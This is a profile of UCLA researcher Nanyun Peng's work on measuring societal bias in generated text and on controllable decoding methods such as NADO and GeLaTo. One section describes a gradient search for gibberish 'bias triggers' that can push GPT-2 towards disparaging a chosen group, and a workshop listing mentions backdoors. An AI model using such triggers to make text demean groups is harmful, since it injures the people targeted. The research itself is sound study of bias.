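# Nanyun (Violet) Peng on societal bias, controllable generation and the alignment of language models

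## Who Nanyun Peng is and what the work is about

Nanyun (Violet) Peng is a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) who works on natural language processing, the study of how computers can handle human language. Much of Peng's research is about machines that write stories, sonnets, puns and conversation. Part of it measures societal bias, meaning that a model's text systematically treats some demographic groups worse than others. Another part is about controllable generation, which means making a model's text meet a stated requirement, such as containing certain words or avoiding toxicity. Peng later worked on aligning models with human preferences. The best-known paper from that work is ExPO, with Chujie Zheng as first author, on moving a model further in the direction training has already moved it. Nearly all these papers are joint work, and Peng is usually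 not the first author.

### Career

Peng studied computational linguistics, economics and computer science at Peking University, then completed a PhD in computer science at Johns Hopkins University in 2017. Peng's early papers were about extracting information from text, such as names from Chinese social media posts. According to Peng's homepage, Peng then spent three years at the University of Southern California (USC) as a research assistant professor and also worked at its Information Sciences Institute, eventually as a research lead. UCLA hired Peng as an assistant professor in 2020 and granted tenure in May 2024. Peng's group there is the PLUS Lab (Peng's Language Understanding and Synthesis).

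NAACL's *Officers* lists Peng as an associate professor at UCLA in 2026 and a 2025–2026 board member of NAACL, the Americas chapter of the field's main professional association. Peng's current position at Amazon is less certain. Peng became a visiting academic there in 2021, in the group then called Alexa AI and now the AGI organisation. Peng's homepage lists the post as current, but the page's news stops in late 2024, so it doesn't show whether Peng was still at Amazon in 2026. Amazon has also funded Peng's research, with sponsored awards in 2022, 2023 and 2024.

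### How a language model writes

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer ends. The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding. It may always take the most likely token, or draw at random so that more likely tokens come up more often. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃, … are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …. Each factor depends only on what came earlier, which makes it awkward to impose a requirement on the finished text, such as that line four rhyme with line two.

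Developers build a modern assistant in stages. They first train a model to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, then fine-tune it on example answers. The model produced by this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is called the SFT checkpoint. Next comes preference training, in which people, or a stand-in for people, say which of two answers they prefer, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to favour the preferred sort. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers fit a reward model to score answers as a stand-in for human preference, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

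### The case for control

Peng's clearest statement of how the work on stories connects to the work on bias is *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness*, a short single-author paper written in 2022 for the early-career track of IJCAI, a general AI conference. The paper begins by arranging writing tasks by their conditional entropy, which is how uncertain the output remains once the input is known. A French sentence largely determines its English translation, while a title leaves most of the story open. Open-ended tasks like storytelling require common sense, knowledge of the world and an understanding of how a long text fits together, and Peng found language models weak in these areas.

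Peng's explanation is that training teaches models surface patterns in sequences of words, when they need to learn meaning, the structure of discourse and background knowledge, "including social norms". Peng attributes bias to the same cause. Models pick up the associations in their training text and may amplify them, for instance by putting derogatory words near female pronouns or words for violence near "Islam". Open-ended tasks make this worse, because the less the input determines the output, the more freedom a model has to produce something offensive.

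Control is the proposed remedy for both. In long writing, it takes the form of planning before writing. Peng's group used information extraction, the subject of the early papers, to pull events and their order out of existing stories, and trained models to produce such plans and then turn them into prose. The plans that came out were often repetitive or violated common sense, so the group added further models to rescore them. For a prompt x and a plan z made of parts z₁, z₂ and so on, the objective is

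Σᵢ −log p(zᵢ | z₁…zᵢ₋₁, x) + Σⱼ λⱼ aⱼ(x, z)

The sum on the left is the planning model's score for the plan. Each aⱼ is a separate model's score for one quality, such as relevance or the order of events, and λⱼ is that score's learned weight.

A plan helps only if the writing model follows it, and in one of the group's early systems slightly under 80% of the planned keywords appeared in the finished story. The group therefore became interested in firmer kinds of control. These include models that insert words in any order instead of writing from left to right, and decoding procedures that push an ordinary model towards a requirement, such as NADO, which the section on control explains. Peng's main example is a sonnet generator, built with Yufei Tian, that was trained on news and stories but no poems. It plans keywords for each line, picks rhymes, adds similes and imagery, and applies metre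 and rhyme during decoding. Human judges rated its sonnets more coherent and more poetic than those of competing systems.

In Peng's work on bias, the requirement is fairness. She calls a system fair when features of its text have similar distributions across the groups the text is about, and biased when they differ. The feature might be toxicity, sentiment or regard. Regard is how favourably a text presents a demographic group, which can differ from the text's overall emotional tone. Distributions matter because decoding usually involves chance, so the same prompt can yield many different answers and a single bad sentence is weak evidence of bias. Peng's group trains classifiers to score each text for the chosen feature.

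This is workable, but a system that insulted every group equally would pass. The paper also notes that a sentence can be unfair to women by abusing them, stereotyping them or driving them away as users, and it repeats a warning from Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues that researchers may end up measuring whatever is convenient. Peng's answer is to keep involving people in deciding what counts as bias.

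The paper surveys the group's own work and does not test the claim that one cause lies behind both problems. The claim seems stronger for stories than for bias. A plan supplies the long-range structure that a model writing word by word lacks, and the group's experiments with plans support this. But a model that understood its training text perfectly, including the social norms in it, could still write prejudiced prose if those norms were prejudiced. Bias doesn't look like a failure to learn more than surface patterns in quite the same way. The link through open-endedness is more convincing, since it requires only that more freedom in what to write leaves more room for both rambling and prejudice. The paper's criticisms of long generated texts are also dated. Its examples of the state of the art come from 2019 and 2020, before preference training became routine, so they are weak evidence of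 what current models can write.

Peng values creativity for its own sake as well as for being a hard test case. The homepage gives the lab's vision as lowering barriers to communication and making AI agents "true companions for humans", and Peng holds that a companion has to be creative to be engaging or to help with complex problems. Progress towards that is hard to track. In 2026 Li-Chun Lu, Peng and others compared four automatic measures of creativity and found that they often disagreed about the same text. The goal is also in some tension with the fairness work, though Peng does not dwell on it. A companion has long conversations on any topic with all sorts of people, and by the 2022 argument, bias has the most room to appear in such conversations.

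### Public statements

Peng's public comments on AI and society are mostly about fairness. In March 2021, UCLA's engineering school held a panel on equity in AI. UCLA Samueli (2021) listed Peng as a speaker alongside Safiya Noble, who co-directed a UCLA centre on the internet, Jungseock Joo, a communication researcher, and Lauren Thomas Quigley of IBM. In an accompanying interview, UCLA Samueli's *Q&A with Professor Violet Peng*, Peng said that AI can learn implicit societal biases from its training data and amplify them, producing disturbing outputs and "crises in trust". Peng also said that human evaluation of the systems' writing was essential at that stage of the research.

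Two years later, just after ChatGPT launched, the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy invited Peng to a panel on what AI would mean for lawyers and legal education. Peng's slides introduce the lab's work on creative writing, understanding events in text, and common sense that varies between cultures, and do not mention risk or regulation. Peng has made no known statement on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it, but that does not show what Peng thinks about either.

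### Conferences and an experiment on reviewers

Peng has been more active on trustworthy AI as an organiser. In May 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in machine learning, hosted a one-day workshop on secure and trustworthy language models (SeT LLM). ICLR's *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* lists eight organisers, including Peng. The workshop's own site also lists Peng but omits one of the eight, Yulia Tsvetkov. SeT LLM's *About The Workshop* invited short papers on privacy leaks, copyright, toxic speech, false statements, attacks on models, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. It announced six invited speakers, including Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon. The schedule on the site was never updated from "TBD", so it doesn't show which papers people presented.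 KDD, a data-mining conference, had a workshop with the same name on its August 2026 programme, but no role for Peng is confirmed.

Peng was one of the five program chairs who ran paper selection for ICLR 2025. In a candidate statement for the NAACL board, Peng takes credit for starting reciprocal review at ICLR, under which authors also serve as reviewers, and says it helped cut the maximum load to three papers per reviewer. Peng later co-edited the proceedings of EMNLP 2025, another big conference in the field.

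The 2025 chairs also ran a randomised trial of an AI system that gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and Peng co-wrote the paper about it, *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025). Submissions had risen by 61% in a year, to 11,603, and authors were complaining of reviews that said little more than "not novel". The system was a chain of five language models, all of them Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Two drafted comments on a review, and the rest merged the drafts, removed errors and nitpicking, and put the result in order. Before reviewing began, the team split the papers at random into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were due to get feedback. About an hour after posting a review, a reviewer due for feedback would get suggestions, such as making a complaint more specific, rereading a passage of the paper or rephrasing a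 rude remark. Reviewers could ignore the advice, and the papers' authors never saw it.

Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that got feedback, compared with 9.4% in the control group. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the first figure excludes 2,692 reviews that were chosen for feedback but that the system classified as needing none, and another 829 whose feedback failed automatic checks. Even if all of those are counted as unrevised, the rate is about 22%, so the feedback did get people to revise.

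It is harder to say whether the feedback led reviewers to write better reviews. Reviews chosen for feedback grew by an average of 14 words more than those in the control group. The abstract's figure of 80 words covers only reviewers who decided to revise, and they may well have been more conscientious anyway. In a blind comparison, two AI researchers preferred the revised version in 89% of 100 pairs, although Thakkar and colleagues took the pairs from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the advice. Across all the reviews, reviewers adopted 17.7% of the suggestions, by Claude's own count. Authors' replies to reviewers grew by 6%. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% for the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, ICLR's own account of the trial, Zou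 and Thakkar read this as a good sign, since the aim was to improve the discussion, not to argue for or against any paper.

### The students behind the fairness work

Emily Sheng did the most to start this work. Peng and Prem Natarajan advised Sheng's PhD at USC, according to a short biography on Underline, which hosts conference talks. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, reported on Sheng's 2019 paper about bias in generated text while Sheng was still a student and Peng was at the Information Sciences Institute. By 2021 Sheng had led three more papers with Peng, Natarajan and Kai-Wei Chang of UCLA, on increasing or reducing bias, personal attacks by chatbots, and the state of the field.

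Jiao Sun, who won a PhD fellowship from Amazon and USC in 2022, wrote with Peng about how Wikipedia describes events in the lives of women and men. Sun then turned to controllable generation, with papers on puns that fit a given context and on how well large models follow constraints. Yixin Wan led a 2023 study of gender bias in reference letters written by language models, with Sun, Chang and Peng among the co-authors. Haoyi Qiu's first paper on bias with Peng, also from 2023, was about the automatic scores researchers use to judge image captions. Qiu has since worked on safety standards that differ from country to country and, in 2026, on how AI agents persuade one another with pictures as well as words. Sheng is the only one of the four whose adviser is on record here. For Sun, Wan and Qiu, the author lists show who worked together, not who supervised whom.

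## Measuring societal bias in machine-written text

To apply Peng's definition of fairness, a researcher must first choose which feature of the text to compare across groups. Many early studies chose sentiment, the overall emotional tone of a text, because off-the-shelf software could already score it. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) argued that sentiment misses part of what matters and proposed measuring regard instead. Much of the group's later work on bias builds on that paper.

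### Regard

One of the paper's examples, "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy," shows the difference between sentiment and regard. XYZ stands for a member of some demographic group. The sentence is cheerful, so its sentiment is positive, but it lowers a reader's opinion of XYZ, so its regard is negative. A sentence about someone known for kindness who died alone has negative sentiment and positive regard. Under the instructions for labelling the sentences, working as a doctor raises regard for XYZ and working as a waitress leaves it unchanged. Being murdered by a neighbour also leaves it unchanged, because the murder isn't a characteristic of the victim.

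Sheng and colleagues wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect, such as "XYZ was known for", and five about occupation, such as "XYZ worked as". They replaced XYZ with a woman, a man, a Black person, a White person, a gay person or a straight person, which gave 60 prompts. GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, continued each prompt 100 times, and the team kept at most one sentence of each continuation. For each prompt, they picked three sentences that VADER, a rule-based sentiment scorer, rated positive and three that it rated negative. They put XYZ back in place of the group so that the group would not sway the labellers, and three people labelled each of the 360 sentences for both sentiment and regard. The masking probably did not hide gender completely, since the paper's masked examples keep words like "her" and "his".

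The labellers agreed moderately well. Their Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.49 for regard and 0.5 for sentiment when options such as "mixed" and "does not make sense" were included. With only positive, neutral and negative labels counted, it rose to 0.67 for regard and 0.60 for sentiment, so people found regard at least as easy to judge as sentiment. The team kept the 302 sentences whose majority label was one of those three.

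Human labels for sentiment and regard had a correlation of 0.95 for the respect prompts but only 0.70 for the occupation prompts. Descriptions of character tend to contain adjectives that convey both sentiment and regard, while a job described in neutral words can still carry high or low status. VADER's sentiment scores matched the human regard labels less well, with correlations of 0.69 for respect and 0.54 for occupation. Some of the weakness of sentiment as a measure of regard therefore comes from the software. For the respect prompts, a scorer that perfectly matched the human sentiment labels would have been nearly as good as a regard scorer.

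Sheng and colleagues next trained a classifier, so that they could score text without more labelling. They fine-tuned BERT, a Google model for analysing text, on 212 of the labelled sentences, with 60 more for validation and 30 for the final test. They report that it got 79% of the test sentences right, against 57% for VADER and 58% for the best of the other trained models. With only 30 test sentences, however, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

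They used the classifier to score 500 new continuations per group for each kind of prompt, from GPT-2 and from an older Google model. For occupation prompts, GPT-2 produced more negative regard for the Black, female and gay groups than for the White, male and straight groups. For respect prompts, it produced more negative regard for the Black, male and gay groups. The Google model showed smaller gaps overall. In examples from a larger GPT-2, the White man worked as a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and president of the United States, while the Black man was "a pimp for 15 years". VADER's sentiment scores showed the same broad pattern as the regard classifier but smaller gaps in negative scores, so the team concluded that studies relying on sentiment may underestimate bias.

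The paper shows the gaps as bar charts, without significance tests. At 500 texts per group, a difference of less than about six percentage points could easily be chance, and the classifier also makes errors. The result for men makes the method somewhat more credible, because it departs from the expected stereotypes. The method is still more useful than the measurements, since GPT-2 is long obsolete.

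### Wikipedia biographies and reference letters

Sun and Peng (2021), in *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, looked for gender bias in Wikipedia biographies, which are written by people. They gathered pages on 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations and used software to pick out the events in the sections on career and personal life. They then ranked the events by how much more often each appeared for one gender. The events most typical of women's career sections included divorce and marriage for writers, and divorce and weddings for actors. For male writers, they included elections and protests. The same elopement appears under "Career" for the actress Loretta Young and under "Personal Life" for her husband, Grant Withers. *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015) had already found that articles about women focus more on marriage and divorce, so Sun and Peng's main contribution is to show where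 on the page those events appear. However, an association test found no such link between events and gender for chefs or musicians.

The biographies also provided material for a study of machine-written text, *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked language models to write reference letters, where bias could keep someone from getting a job. Earlier research had found that letters written by people tend to describe men as "agentic" (leading, achieving, taking initiative) and women as "communal" (warm, helpful, cooperative), and that employers prefer the agentic style.

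In the simpler test, ChatGPT wrote 120 letters, each from only a name, a gender, an age and an occupation. Wan and colleagues counted words from nine lists and computed an odds ratio for each list by dividing the odds of such a word in letters for men by the odds in letters for women. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Agentic words scored 1.18 and leadership words 1.07, while communal words scored 0.91 and words about personal life 0.84. Words about professionalism scored 1.00. These differences run in the expected direction, but most are small and the sample of letters is also small.

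The bigger test is closer to how people use such tools. The team took biographies from the Wikipedia collection and swapped names and genders, so that a man and a woman could have the same career. ChatGPT wrote 6,028 usable letters from these, and Alpaca, a small open model, wrote 4,228. Classifiers then measured what share of each letter's sentences was formal, positive or agentic. For each style the team calculated

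t = (mean for men − mean for women) / √(s²ₘ/nₘ + s²_f/n_f)

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of letters.

| Style | ChatGPT: t (p-value) | Alpaca: t (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | 1.48 (0.07) | 3.04 (0.001) |
| Positive | 5.93 (below 0.001) | 1.47 (0.07) |
| Agentic | 10.47 (below 0.001) | 8.42 (below 0.001) |

Wan and colleagues call all six differences significant, but they use a threshold of 0.1. At the usual 0.05, ChatGPT's difference in formality and Alpaca's in positivity are not significant. The difference in agency is well supported for both models. However, a small difference can produce a large t if there are enough letters. Assuming equal numbers of letters for men and women, the gap in agency is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation for each model. That would be hard to notice in a single letter, though it could matter across thousands of applicants.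 The agency classifier also learned from examples that ChatGPT wrote, so its scores partly reflect how ChatGPT writes agentic language.

The evidence on individual words is weaker. ChatGPT's most typical adjectives for women included "warm" and "emotional", but its typical nouns for women included "trailblazer" and "icon", and "kind" and "charming" were typical of men. A follow-up test found an association with gender stereotypes, but the team ran it only on words they had already picked out as possibly stereotyped, which made a positive result more likely.

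The study's most original idea is that a model may add bias when it makes things up. Wan and colleagues used another model to check whether the biography supported each sentence of a letter, and treated unsupported sentences as invented. They then tested whether the invented sentences in letters for men were more formal, positive or agentic than the whole letter, and whether those in letters for women were less so. Several tests strongly supported this pattern, and the team concluded that invention amplifies bias.

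The results don't really support that conclusion. For ChatGPT, the invented sentences in women's letters were significantly less agentic than the full letters. But the test of whether they were *more* agentic in men's letters gave a p-value of 1.00, which in a one-sided test means the difference ran strongly the other way. So invented sentences were less agentic for both genders. For formality and positivity, and for Alpaca, the invented text also differs from the full letter in the same direction for men and women in every case. One plausible reason is that much of the "invented" text is the ordinary courtesy of a reference letter, like calling someone a joy to work with, which no biography would support. Showing amplification would require comparing the gap between men and women in the invented sentences with the gap in the whole letters.

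Wan and Kai-Wei Chang studied agency again, without Peng, in *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2025). The paper tested ChatGPT, Mistral and Llama 3, which are also now some generations old, on biographies, reviews of professors and reference letters. Wan and Chang found more gender bias in the models' text than in human-written text, and telling the models to avoid bias often made it worse.

### Attacks and personas in chatbots

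A model can also harm the person it is talking to. In *Nice Try, Kiddo* (2020), Sheng, Chang and colleagues studied replies that attack a person instead of answering the point. They collected 14,585 pairs of Twitter posts and human replies on four topics: Black Lives Matter, MeToo, veganism and working from home. They then had DialoGPT, a chatbot model built on GPT-2, reply to the same posts. In a first sample of 300 DialoGPT replies per topic, annotators gave 56 labels for kinds of personal attack to the replies about Black Lives Matter, 36 to those about MeToo, 28 to those about veganism and 15 to those about working from home. These counts are not rates, because the team deliberately picked half the sample for phrases like "you are", and one reply could get several labels. But a classifier run on the full collection found a similar pattern in both DialoGPT's and the human replies.

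Sheng and colleagues stress that the two topics with the most attacks concern marginalised groups. With only two such topics, it is hard to tell whether they drew more attacks because they concern marginalised groups or because the arguments were heated. The study included veganism as a heated topic that does not concern a marginalised group, but a single comparison is weak evidence.

Their remedy worked during decoding and did not change the model's weights. They listed phrases that are much more common in attacks than in other replies, such as "you're a troll", and harmless phrases with the opposite pattern. At each step the software sampled ten candidate tokens and accepted the first one that left the latest five tokens no closer in meaning to the attack phrases than to the harmless ones. If none passed, it deleted the previous token and tried again, up to five times per reply. A reply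 accusing a poster of having "a victim complex" became "This is so true." The classifier and human judges both found fewer attacks with this method than with any other single method the team tried. Its replies scored 4.4 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 4.3 for ordinary DialoGPT.

A chatbot's behaviour can also change when a developer gives it a persona, such as "I am a woman". In *Revealing Persona Biases in Dialogue Systems*, Sheng, Arnold and colleagues (2021) tried 17 personas on DialoGPT and Facebook's Blender chatbot. They tested whether replies avoided four things: using offensive language, agreeing with insults about a group, reacting negatively to the idea of a group doing some job, and assuming someone's gender from their occupation. Surprisingly, personas seemed to help. Blender's average pass rate rose from 68.3% without a persona to between 83.9% and 88.9% with one.

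But about three quarters of Blender's gain came from the gender test. When asked for a chef's name, Blender without a persona said "I don't know his name". With a persona, it talked about being a bad cook, which avoided a gendered pronoun. Thirteen of the 17 personas made Blender do worse on offensive language. The Black persona had the lowest pass rate, 80.8% against 92.7% for no persona, but Sheng and colleagues suspected that the classifier was flagging harmless remarks, such as one about having many Black friends.

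Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Personalized Stochastic Parrots More Dangerous?*, repeated the exercise with 162 personas and added ChatGPT, Alpaca and Vicuna, another open model. They dropped the gender test, and the benefit largely disappeared. With a persona, average pass rates were slightly higher on two of the five new tests and lower on three. The biggest change was in the pass rate for avoiding toxic replies to toxic prompts, which fell from 87.6% to 83.1%. ChatGPT's scores varied most between personas, and Wan and colleagues count this variation as bias. But the personas include Adolf Hitler, and a model that imitates him well will score badly, so some of the variation may only show that ChatGPT was better at following instructions.

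### How far to trust the measures

All these studies rely on software to score text, and that software may itself be biased. Qiu, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning*, tested this for CLIPScore, which uses a pretrained model to rate how well a caption fits a picture. They assembled 92,049 pictures of people with various professions, activities and objects, and gave each picture a correct caption and one with the gender swapped. For 55% of these professions, activities and objects, CLIPScore's accuracy at scoring the correct caption higher differed significantly between men and women. It was more accurate for women with necklaces, for example, and for men who were miners.

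A biased score does more damage when developers train on it. Qiu and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward for a captioning model, and the model's gender errors on their pictures rose from 6.3% to 6.8%. This small rise shows how a fault in a reward can pass into a model, which is also a worry with the reward models used in preference training. Combining CLIPScore with CIDEr, an older score that compares a caption's wording with reference captions, removed all the measured bias and agreed better with human ratings. CIDEr was almost certain to do well on this test because the reference caption already contained the right gender. The combination also requires reference captions, whereas one of CLIPScore's main conveniences is that it works without them.

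Haoyi Qiu and Peng have also studied whether machine-written text is accurate. AMRFact creates false summaries by altering a structured representation of a true summary's meaning, then uses them to train a detector of factual errors in summaries. Their 2024 evaluation of vision-language models scores picture descriptions both for what they invent and for how much of the picture they cover, because a model can avoid mistakes by describing very little.

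Others have criticised the prompts because ten handwritten openings are a narrow sample of language. In 2022, Sarah Alnegheimish, Alicia Guo and Yi Sun found that measured gender bias depends heavily on how researchers word such templates, and they recommended using natural sentences instead. Jwala Dhamala and colleagues had already built a set of prompts from Wikipedia. Peng's group addressed the general point in its 2021 persona paper, arguing that automatically collected prompts give more variety, while handwritten ones let a researcher target a particular harm. This seems a fair defence of using templates, but not of relying on one small set of them.

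Decoding also complicates comparisons. A 2021 survey by Sheng, Chang, Prem Natarajan and Peng included an experiment on decoding methods, and Sheng and colleagues cite it for the point that each method has its own biases. Their persona study has this problem because Blender used a fixed search for likely replies and DialoGPT sampled at random, so differences between the two don't come only from the models.

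Wan and colleagues also applied the regard classifier to text very different from its training sentences. They used it on chatbot replies, many of which mention no demographic group, and treated the result as a measure of respect for users in general. One reply they present as showing low regard came from ChatGPT playing a lower-class person. It only restated the user's sentence in mock dialect, calling a warning shot "a big ol' warning". The reply may have other faults, but it does not show low regard for a group in the 2019 sense.

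The benchmarks have raised similar doubts. In 2021 Su Lin Blodgett and four colleagues, again not including Peng, examined four popular bias datasets and found many items for which it was unclear what stereotype, if any, they tested. One of the four was StereoSet, which Wan and colleagues used two years later to test whether chatbots agree with stereotypes. Their examples show the difficulty. They count the prompt "Bangladesh has lots of sweatshops" as a stereotype and list Alpaca's agreement as harmful, but the sentence is also a claim about an industry, and it might be true.

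Peng's group had by then proposed a partial answer. In *On Measures of Biases and Harms in NLP*, Dev, Sheng and colleagues (2021) sorted 43 existing measures by the harms they capture: stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanisation, erasure (leaving a group out) and worse service for some groups. They found that many measures mix several of these harms. A test that pairs nationalities with adjectives, for example, does not distinguish "Canadians are nice", a stereotype, from "Uzbekistanis are bad", an insult. The group therefore proposed questions that anyone publishing a measure should answer, such as how it defines bias, which culture it applies to, where its data came from and whether a good score could ever show that bias is absent.

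Dev and colleagues applied the same questions to the regard paper and noted that it never explicitly defines bias. This is a little harsh, since the paper does call a model biased when its text systematically favours some groups over others. But it does not explain which harms follow, and low regard can reflect either a stereotype or general contempt. Dev and colleagues also warn that documenting a measure doesn't make it valid, and may even give a bad one false authority.

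## Controlling what a language model writes

Peng's group first tried to change the bias in a model's text by changing the text that goes into the model. The group's later methods change the probabilities used to pick each token during decoding, and they work for many requirements besides fairness.

### Bias triggers

Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation*, looked for "triggers", which are short, usually gibberish sequences of tokens that go before a prompt and shift regard for the group it names. Safety prompts, covered in the section on alignment, also go before a user's request, but people write them and can read them.

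A computer search finds the trigger. It starts from a row of filler words and uses the model's gradients, which show how a change in the input would affect the probability of a given output. It replaces one token at a time until no replacement improves a score. To define the score, the team reused the labelled sentences from their 2019 paper. Let F(r, d) be the total log-probability the model gives to sentences with regard r when they follow prompts about group d. To expose bias against group A relative to group B, the search maximises

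F(negative, A) + F(positive, B) − F(positive, A) − F(negative, B)

To even out regard between the groups, it maximises

F(neutral, A) + F(positive, A) + F(neutral, B) + F(positive, B) − F(negative, A) − F(negative, B)

The team tried both kinds of trigger on the smallest GPT-2, comparing men with women, Black with White people, and gay with straight people. Triggers meant to turn the model against one group could widen or reverse the gap GPT-2 already showed. Turning it against some groups was harder than turning it against others, which Sheng and colleagues suspect partly reflects the model's existing bias. Triggers meant to even out the treatment of two groups narrowed the gap in negative regard for all three pairs. Human ratings of a sample showed similar patterns.

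The paper's results are clearer for the chatbot DialoGPT, which answered questions like "What was Molly known for?" Average regard was 0.30 for typically Black names and 0.37 for typically White names. With a trigger meant to even out regard, the averages rose to 0.53 and 0.52. The gap also shrank, from 0.08 to 0.02, for names left out of the search for the trigger.

The original gap of 0.07 is less certain than the p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁴ reported by Sheng and colleagues suggests. When they split the names at random 100 times, the gap between the halves had a standard deviation of 0.03. The original gap is a little over two standard deviations, so its p-value should be about 0.02. By the same reasoning, the gap of 0.04 they found between male and female names could easily be chance.

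Triggers are also crude. One that evened out regard for Black and White people pushed GPT-2 towards writing about nature and photography, so part of the improvement came from the change of topic. The search needs access to the model's internals, and it can also be used to create bias. The classifier that scored most of the results was trained on the sentences that guided the search, which makes the human ratings important.

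### NADO

A trigger steers every text the same way, regardless of what the model goes on to write. The group's decoding method for reducing personal attacks responded only to the latest five tokens of the text. Many requirements, such as containing a given set of words, apply to a whole text. An oracle is a function that checks whether a finished text meets such a requirement.

Meng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Text Generation with Neurally-Decomposed Oracle*, turned the oracle's verdict on the whole text into guidance for each token. Their method is called NADO. Let R be the probability that a text sampled from the base model will pass the oracle, given the tokens so far. The controlled probability of a token is then

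q(token) = p(token) × R(after the token) / R(before the token)

where p is the base model's probability. Suppose the next token must be A or B, with base probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. If the model picks A, 10% of the texts it might go on to write will pass, and if it picks B, 90% will. Before the choice, R is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. The new probability of A is 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.26, or about 0.31, and that of B is 0.2 × 0.9 / 0.26, or about 0.69. B becomes the favourite, but A remains possible because some good texts begin with it.

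Multiplying these probabilities along a whole text cancels every R except the first and the last. The last is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. The controlled model, q*, therefore gives failing texts a probability of zero. It gives each passing text its base-model probability divided by R₀, the base model's overall pass rate, so the relative probabilities of passing texts stay the same.

This is also the smallest change that satisfies the oracle, in a precise sense. KL divergence measures how far one distribution q departs from another, p:

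KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

For any q that produces only passing texts, substituting p = R₀q* gives

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖q*) − log R₀

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖q*) is never negative and equals zero only when q is q*. So q* is the closest to the base model. Meng and colleagues write the divergence in reverse, as KL(p‖q), which is infinite whenever the base model can produce a failing text, but their solution is correct for KL(q‖p).

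Nobody can calculate R exactly for a large model, because there are too many possible continuations, so NADO trains a small neural network to estimate it. The base model writes sample texts, the oracle marks each one as a pass or a fail, and the network learns to predict that mark from every partial version of the text. An acceptable opening sometimes gets a fail because of what came later, but over many samples the average mark for an opening approaches its true pass rate. The method needs no human-labelled examples beyond any used to build the oracle, and it does not change the base model's weights. If passing texts are very rare, a partly trained network can steer the sampling towards them, and training reweights the samples to correct for this.

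A bad estimate of R can lead the model to choose a worse token. If the network estimated A's pass rate as 0.3 instead of 0.1, A's probability in the example would be 0.57, and the model would usually take the worse option. Meng and colleagues proved that if every estimate is within a factor δ of the truth, the KL divergence between the ideal model and the actual one is below (2L + 2) ln δ for a text of L tokens. The limit drops to 2 ln δ if the estimates are consistent, meaning that R before a token is the weighted average of R after each possible token, as 0.26 is in the example. For 20 tokens and estimates within a factor of 1.1, the two limits are about 4.0 and 0.19. The training therefore penalises inconsistency, but it can't remove every error, so some failing texts still get through.

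The main experiment used CommonGen, a test in which a model must write a sentence using three to five given words. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-2 Large included 87.0% of the words, and NADO raised this to 97.1%. BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, rose from 23.5 to 30.8. In a harder version, the base model was not given the required words and included 8.5% of them by chance. NADO, with preliminary training on good examples, raised this to 96.1%. Human judges' overall rating rose from 2.37 to 2.47 out of 3, compared with 2.56 for sentences written by people.

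In the other experiment, the oracle was a classifier that judged whether an English translation of casual Spanish was formal. NADO raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.53 and BLEU from 16.98 to 21.04. FUDGE, an earlier method whose guide learns from separate labelled data, reached 0.51 for formality and 17.96 for BLEU. The gain in formality is small, and Meng and colleagues found that NADO often achieved it by removing words like "uh" and "gonna".

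They suggest using NADO against societal bias, but Peng defines bias as a difference between groups across many texts, which an oracle that checks one text at a time can't detect. A variant of NADO might help, because it requires a chosen share of texts to pass instead of all of them. A developer could require the same share of favourable texts for every group. Meng and colleagues derived the formula for this variant but did not test it.

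In *DiNADO*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) separated the relative values of R for different tokens from its overall scale at each step, because only the relative values affect which token is chosen. This made training more stable. They also showed how to merge the controller into the base model's weights, which removes the extra computation when the model writes.

### Exact calculation on a simpler model

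Another line of work, with Honghua Zhang and Guy Van den Broeck of UCLA, avoids learning R. *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) presents GeLaTo, a method that builds a simpler stand-in for the language model and calculates R exactly for the stand-in.

The stand-in is a hidden Markov model. At each position it is in one of a fixed number of hidden states, and that state alone determines the probabilities of the current token and the next state. The team trains it on text sampled from the language model so that it imitates that model. It writes poorly, but it only supplies R, and the language model still supplies the base probabilities. Because what follows depends only on the current hidden state, a program can work backwards from the end of the text, adding up the probability of success over all continuations without listing them.

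This method has two advantages over NADO. First, every finished text complies, because R is exactly zero for any token after which the requirement can't be satisfied, and the software never picks such a token. Second, a developer can change the requirement without retraining, because the stand-in is not trained on any particular requirement, while NADO needs a new network for each kind. However, R is exact only for the stand-in, so if the stand-in imitates the language model poorly, the text will still comply but may be clumsy.

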